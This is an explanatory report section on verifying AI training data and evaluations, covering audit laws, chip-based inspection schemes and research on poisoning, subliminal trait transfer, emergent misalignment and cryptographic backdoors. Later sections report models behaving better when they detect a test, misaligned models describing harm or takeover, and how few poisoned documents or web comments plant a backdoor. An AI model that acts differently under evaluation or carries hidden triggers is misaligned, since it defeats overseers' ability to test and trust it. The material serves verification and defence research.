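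The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not joined informal talks with the office. Another asked about safety, security and independent evaluations. According to Mondaq, a provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient.

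Evaluating a model is a poor way to find out what it was trained on, because membership inference is unreliable. The office could learn more if the provider had committed to its dataset before training. Suppose 1% of the records came from a source that the summary leaves out. If the office picked 300 records at random and the provider had to open them, there would be a 95% chance that at least one came from that source. The provider could still have trained on data outside the commitment, so the office would also need some check on the training itself.

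California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level description of their training data on their websites. The description covers, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. Developers write the description themselves, and the law sets up no procedure for checking it.

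None of these duties would cover the hospital developer's tuberculosis model, which does only one task and generates no content. In the EU it would probably count as a high-risk system built into a regulated product. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to August 2028.

### Auditors and their access

In the United States, outside checks on the largest developers are mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House promising to hire external auditors. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the auditors should assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, which methods to use, how much the auditors may see or whether anyone must publish the results.

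Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor could therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the work.

Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that Google supported, use a scale with three levels of access:

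- With black-box access, the evaluator can send questions and read the answers, but gets only minimal documentation of the training data.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal values, a general description of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests.
- With white-box access, the evaluator sees the weights, the architecture and the full training data.

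The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits the companies that sign it to giving evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what that means. Of the levels of access evaluators might be given, only white-box access would let them check a claim about training data directly. A proof of training could remove the need for white-box access, but such proofs are not yet practical for the models these evaluators would examine.

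Government institutes have more experience than the new auditors. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. PPC Land reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set a 30-day period for government review of powerful models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A developer could not reconstruct a trustworthy training record in that time, so reviewers would have to rely on any cryptographic commitments it had made during the training run.

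CAISI is also studying ways to test models and data that must stay confidential. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the PySyft software. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft to run such evaluations, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not require any developer to take part. AVERI has already used these tools in the double-blind test of Gemini.

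Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. Developers of leading models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. The auditor checks compliance with the law, including the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the audit does not by itself establish what data went into a model.

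The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing results. California will allow only people on a state register to audit AI systems, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Registered auditors could do several of the jobs in the table above, such as choosing samples and issuing challenges, if the law let them demand the records.

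### Agreements between states

Checks between governments have to withstand much stronger opponents. A state that wants to break an agreement can control the data centre, order its companies to help and assign its best hackers to defeat the check. The developer could also commit to a harmless dataset, train a model on it for the inspectors, and secretly train another model elsewhere.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to expose such hidden runs by having the chips keep records. It would work as follows:

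1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each AI chip pauses and stores a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and gives the inspectors its hash.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international register of who owns each one. They look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides replay parts of it on a cluster that both trust and that has no network connection.
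5. On the same cluster, they run programs that check whether the training followed the agreed rules.

A rule about training data might forbid code for exploiting security flaws, and a rule about test results might set a maximum score on a benchmark of dangerous skills. The inspectors would not need to see the data or the weights to learn whether the developer had followed the rules. Because the developer has to explain every hash on an inspected chip, the inspectors could also discover an undeclared run, which a dataset commitment alone cannot reveal.

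The number of inspections needed to catch a forbidden run depends on the share of chips it uses. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Inspecting 60 random chips over the year gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that took part. For a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, Shavit assumed a stock of ten million chips more powerful than the H100 and estimated that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021 to check nuclear sites.

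The plan depended on a reliable way to detect forged transcripts, and none existed. The protocol described earlier, which Shavit later developed with Choi and Duvenaud, solved only part of the problem. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and inspectors cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

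Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that the test results are genuine, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Most of the methods in this report help only with the first two. For the others, Baker and colleagues rely on measures such as power meters, satellite images and intelligence work.

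One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one does not defeat the whole system. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology, though they work only if somebody who knows about a violation reveals it. States could probably defeat the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of open problems.

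*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names three difficulties with verifying test results: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets and making the test informative. Enclaves could help with the first two if the hashes of the tested and deployed models match. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government, and the attacks on enclaves in 2025 support that view. They argue that physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

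### The case for mandatory commitments

The strongest reason to require commitments by law is that they must be made before training. A developer can publish a proof or admit an auditor after a dispute begins, but it cannot go back and commit to its data. If lawmakers wait until proofs of training are practical, the models released in the meantime will have no records that anyone can check.

Commitments would also make existing laws easier to enforce. A fine for a misleading training summary deters a developer only if the regulator can show that the summary was misleading. Developers with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Shavit suggests that some companies would accept rules if they were confident that their competitors were following them too.

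Commitments alone would add little cost, because a large developer can hash even a very large dataset quickly. Replay and full proofs need much more computation, and the overhead of 2% to 10% for the largest training runs is still only an estimate. Shavit notes that developers would accept an extra 1% far more readily than 20%, and that very strict verification may make countries less likely to comply with arms control agreements. A law could start by requiring commitments from only the largest developers, as Illinois does for audits by setting a revenue limit, and add sampled replay later.

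Developers also worry about trade secrets. A salted commitment reveals almost nothing, but opening records or replaying training exposes confidential information. Hurel and colleagues list the risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. A regulator that collected every developer's datasets and weights would be an obvious target for spies. It could instead hold only the hashes and run its checks on a jointly trusted cluster, although someone would have to build and guard that cluster.

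Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power. They recommend limiting verification to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A law requiring attested hardware would make a few chip makers indispensable. NVIDIA's position would be awkward because it makes the GPUs that would sign the evidence and has also promised to submit to an external auditor itself. The problem is worse between states, since a country may not trust chips designed by a rival's companies. Shavit suggests open-source designs for the part of the chip that signs records, so that outsiders can look for backdoors, and some chip makers have agreed to adopt such a design. A law could also specify what evidence is required and accept replay or a zero-knowledge proof in place of a hardware report.

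The hardest objection to answer is that an official with hundreds of models to review might accept a valid proof without asking whether the developer proved anything important. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a limit on a test score, may not achieve the policy's aim. The Transparency Coalition cites a cautionary case from financial auditing, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light.

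Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring each certificate to state in plain words what it covers and leaves out. The hospital developer's certificate might state that the weights came from 400,000 committed images and that nobody checked the diagnoses. Regulators would also need to keep the right to examine a model themselves, even when its certificate is valid, and to publish their findings.

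## What verified data and scores show about behaviour

Suppose every proof in the hospital case is valid. The developer committed to the group's 400,000 X-rays before training, and a proof shows that the weights were trained on them. Another proof confirms the score of 91% on the evaluator's 2,000 images, and each answer in the clinic comes with evidence that the same weights produced it.

From the proofs, the hospital group knows that the developer trained on its archive and nothing else. A publisher in the same position could learn whether the data included its articles in the exact form it holds them. The evaluator knows that the developer did not invent the score and that no larger model or hidden radiologist supplied the answers. The doctors know that they are using the model the evaluator tested. The proofs would also fail if an engineer had mistakenly trained on the wrong folder or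 installed last month's weights.

Doctors mainly want to know how the model will behave with their next patient. To infer this from the proofs, they would have to assume that people can predict a model's behaviour from its training data, or that a model that did well on a test will do well elsewhere. Experiments have shown that both assumptions can fail.

### Poison in the declared data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Often this behaviour is a backdoor, which only a particular trigger sets off. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many examples this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250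 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In each of these documents, a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

Models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents learned to write gibberish after a trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack required no more poisoned documents, and the 250 made up 0.00016% of its training text. In attacks on fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

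An auditor who sampled the dataset would almost certainly miss the 250 documents. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them, so an auditor who opened 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

If a trainer adds poisoned documents without declaring them, replay can expose the addition, as it did in the tests by Liu and Sharma. But if the same 250 documents are in the committed dataset, replay will show no discrepancy, and a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's report would also be valid. An honest developer may not know the documents are poisoned.

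Outsiders can get text into such datasets because developers collect much of it from the open web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. About 72% of the simulated comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. To plant 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

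It is less clear whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, although they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data for every later stage. The backdoor survived, and it worked more often in larger models. General benchmarks did not reveal it. After the first stage, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

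In two other studies, however, later training weakened or deactivated the planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival. After instruction tuning, their larger models kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The four studies planted different behaviours in different ways, and all used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For now, developers cannot assume that later training will remove planted behaviour.

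### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. A poisoned document, by contrast, usually contains something odd that a careful reader could notice. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They trained a "student" copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, and the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment, a tendency towards harmful or hostile answers, also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

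This account of the original experiment comes from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a trait too. Their teacher models reworded 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and another AI model rejected any version that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher became 19 points more likely to choose dolphins. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two to three points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as strong when the teacher reworded sentences that insulted dolphins.

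If a supplier generated a dataset this way, a person could read every record and find nothing wrong, and all the proofs about the dataset would be valid.

The effect may be fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models only when they fine-tuned with LoRA. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt in the test differed from the one used in training. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student model's answers with the original system prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The original study got its most reliable results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation holds there.

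In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made the method work between different models. They told Google's Gemma 3 to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday instructions briefly. They then removed every answer that hinted at the subject and trained four models on the rest, two of them made by OpenAI. The preference appeared in nearly all combinations of models and subjects. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably removed it, including a filter model given a full description of the attack and a different model that reworded every answer.

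The attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and the main experiments used only poisoned examples. An outsider who can add a few hundred documents would therefore achieve little with this attack. The danger is greater for a company that buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier.

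Records of origin could help more here than inspecting the content. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. A buyer could do this with a signed record that names the model and its instructions, but not with one that contains only a hash and a licence.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can have unexpected effects even when its contents are well understood. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then talked about harming people and taking over the world in response to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

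Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each model once on secure code and once on insecure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

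Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The same committed dataset can therefore leave one model's character unchanged and badly damage another's. In five of the seven affected runs, the models had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping training early would have avoided it. A proof of training could confirm how many updates the developer ran, but a verifier would need experiments like these to know how many were safe.

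According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason for such broad effects is still contested, partly because researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Without an accepted theory, nobody can work out which tendencies a model will have from a list of its training sources.

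### Backdoors in the random numbers

Training also depends on random numbers, for example to set the starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can exploit these numbers. In its example, a bank hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications, such as to a few digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

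One construction uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a bank's loan model. The company that trains the model adds a check to the finished version that tests whether the least important digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Only the holder of the private key can produce such an application, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the honest version. A proof of training would stop this attack, because the declared training would not produce the added check.

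Another construction would pass such a proof. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer picks random directions, measures every input along them and learns a weighted sum of the results. The dishonest company uses the bank's data and follows the agreed algorithm exactly, but it picks directions that look random but share a hidden pattern. A small secret shift in any input then reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Their result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve. They obtained a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, but not for language models.

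They also explain how verified training could prevent this. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. A commitment to starting weights would not be enough if the trainer chose them itself. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues comes much closer, because it derives the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data. The trainer can vary only a 32-bit number, which is probably far too little freedom to build in a hidden pattern.

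A developer could still plant a backdoor through the declared data, but this kind may be easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who control only the labels on the training examples, meaning the responses that the model learns to give. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on a similar set of examples. Kaneko proves that the defender needs no more examples than the attacker used, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the theory.

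However, the defender needs the weights and a representative sample of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. That sample may be hard to obtain if triggers are rare. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the hidden rule or tamper with the random numbers. Verified training with fair random numbers would rule out the tampering. A committed dataset would preserve the poisoned examples, but investigators would still have to identify them.

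### What a score says about untested inputs

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent tries is (1 − q)^500. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.6%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.6%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts:

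| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a small service, but it could mean 600 failures a day for one that receives 100,000 such requests daily. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

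The limit also holds only for requests like those in the test. If the evaluator wrote all 500 in English, the limit doesn't apply to requests in Swahili. If none contained a backdoor's trigger, the test could not detect the backdoor. Testing three million prompts of the same kind would not solve either problem.

In the hospital case, a score of 91% on 2,000 X-rays suggests a long-run accuracy of about 90% to 92% on similar images. If only 40 of those X-rays show children, even getting all 40 right is consistent with an error rate of up to 7% for children. The score also doesn't measure accuracy on images from types of scanner that the evaluator did not include.

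Tan and colleagues add that test sets can contain errors, fail to reveal overfitting and differ from the data a model receives in use. A zero-knowledge proof does not reduce these problems, and hiding the test questions and answers can make the problems harder to spot.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model treats test prompts and ordinary requests alike. Developers and outside testers have found that recent language models do not always do this. Some write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to detect a test, and misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed internal signs of that detection. The size of the effect is hard to measure because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

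Suppose a model recognises 300 of the 500 harmful requests as a test and always refuses those. Only the other 200 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. If the model recognised all 500, the test would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. An evaluator usually does not know how many prompts the model recognised, so cannot correct the limit.

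Cryptography offers little help when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A double-blind test keeps the questions from the developer's staff, but the model still has to read them. Verifiable inference confirms that the tested weights are the ones in use, but the same weights can behave differently in the two settings. Evaluators can make tests look more like real use, for instance by basing prompts on real conversations, though they cannot easily show that they have removed every clue that the model is being tested.

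### Tracing a failure through the record

A fixed record is most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose a clinic finds that the hospital developer's model misses tuberculosis whenever an X-ray has a small mark in one corner. Without records, the developer might blame the clinic's software, and nobody could be sure which version of the model had given the wrong answers. With the records, investigators could work as follows:

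1. They use the proofs attached to the wrong answers to confirm that the committed weights produced them. They also check for changes around the weights, such as different instructions.
2. They send marked images to the same model to reproduce the failure.
3. They test saved checkpoints to find out when the failure first appeared. If it persisted once it had appeared, they can halve the range with each test, so a run with 100 segments takes about seven tests.
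4. They examine the records that the developer used up to that point, looking for marked images with wrong labels.
5. They use the signatures on those records to find out who supplied them and which other models were trained on them.

Schreiber and Goldstein used the third step to find where misalignment began, saving a checkpoint every five updates. This method is better at showing when a behaviour started than when its cause entered training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, backdoors began to work only after the models had seen enough poisoned documents, so some of the responsible records would come well before the first bad checkpoint.

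#### Searching the data

According to *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), methods that look for suspicious training examples require access to the training data. A cryptographic commitment to the data prevents the developer from secretly deleting suspicious records before an investigation, but investigators still need permission to see the records or a way to query them privately.

Traits without visible content are much harder to trace than a visible mark in the corner of an image. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a known behaviour. They passed animal preferences to three small models through number sequences, then tried to find the numbers responsible.

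In one model, the best of these methods worked well for a preference for dogs. Training on the 10% of tokens it ranked highest had the same effect as training on all of them. It was much less successful for a preference for elephants. When the researchers ranked whole examples rather than tokens, the methods found almost nothing in the largest model except when the animal was a dog. They could not explain these differences. Another approach, which looks for the few tokens on which differently trained teachers disagree, gave the strongest results overall, but it requires several comparison teachers, which real investigators may not have. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites further methods for finding the part of a harmless-looking dataset that carries a trait.

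All the methods Weckbecker and colleagues tested started from a known trait. They could help explain a failure someone had already noticed, but could not list every unwanted trait in a dataset.

#### Retraining without suspect records

Once investigators have identified a bad source, the developer can remove it, retrain and prove that the new dataset excludes it. Weckbecker and colleagues cite evidence that filtering data before training is one of the few measures that resist later tampering. Safety training afterwards tends to suppress behaviour that a little more fine-tuning can bring back.

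Retraining a tuberculosis model is an ordinary expense, but retraining a leading language model could take months, so its developer would probably try further training on clean data first, with the mixed results described above. Retraining also helps only if the list of suspect data is complete. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor, so a developer who found only half of 500 poisoned documents could retrain and end up with the same backdoor.

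#### Examining the model itself

Researchers can also examine the weights directly, and a published commitment lets several laboratories check that they are studying the same model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a model that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers increased this activity, the model became misaligned. An auditor could watch for the same pattern in other versions of the model. But the researchers were looking for the cause of a known problem, and one pattern would not reveal every kind of misbehaviour.

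Behavioural audits have also had partial success. Draganov and colleagues had an AI system question their altered models at length, and prompted the models to complete phrases such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes detected the planted preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a password. Unlike the 11 defences applied to the data, the audits could find a problem without knowledge of how the attack worked.

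Repairing a model changes its weights, so evaluators have to test it again, and they need to look beyond the original failure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in practice. All three made misalignment less common, but it still appeared in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts. A test that repeated only the original questions could therefore overstate how well the repair worked.
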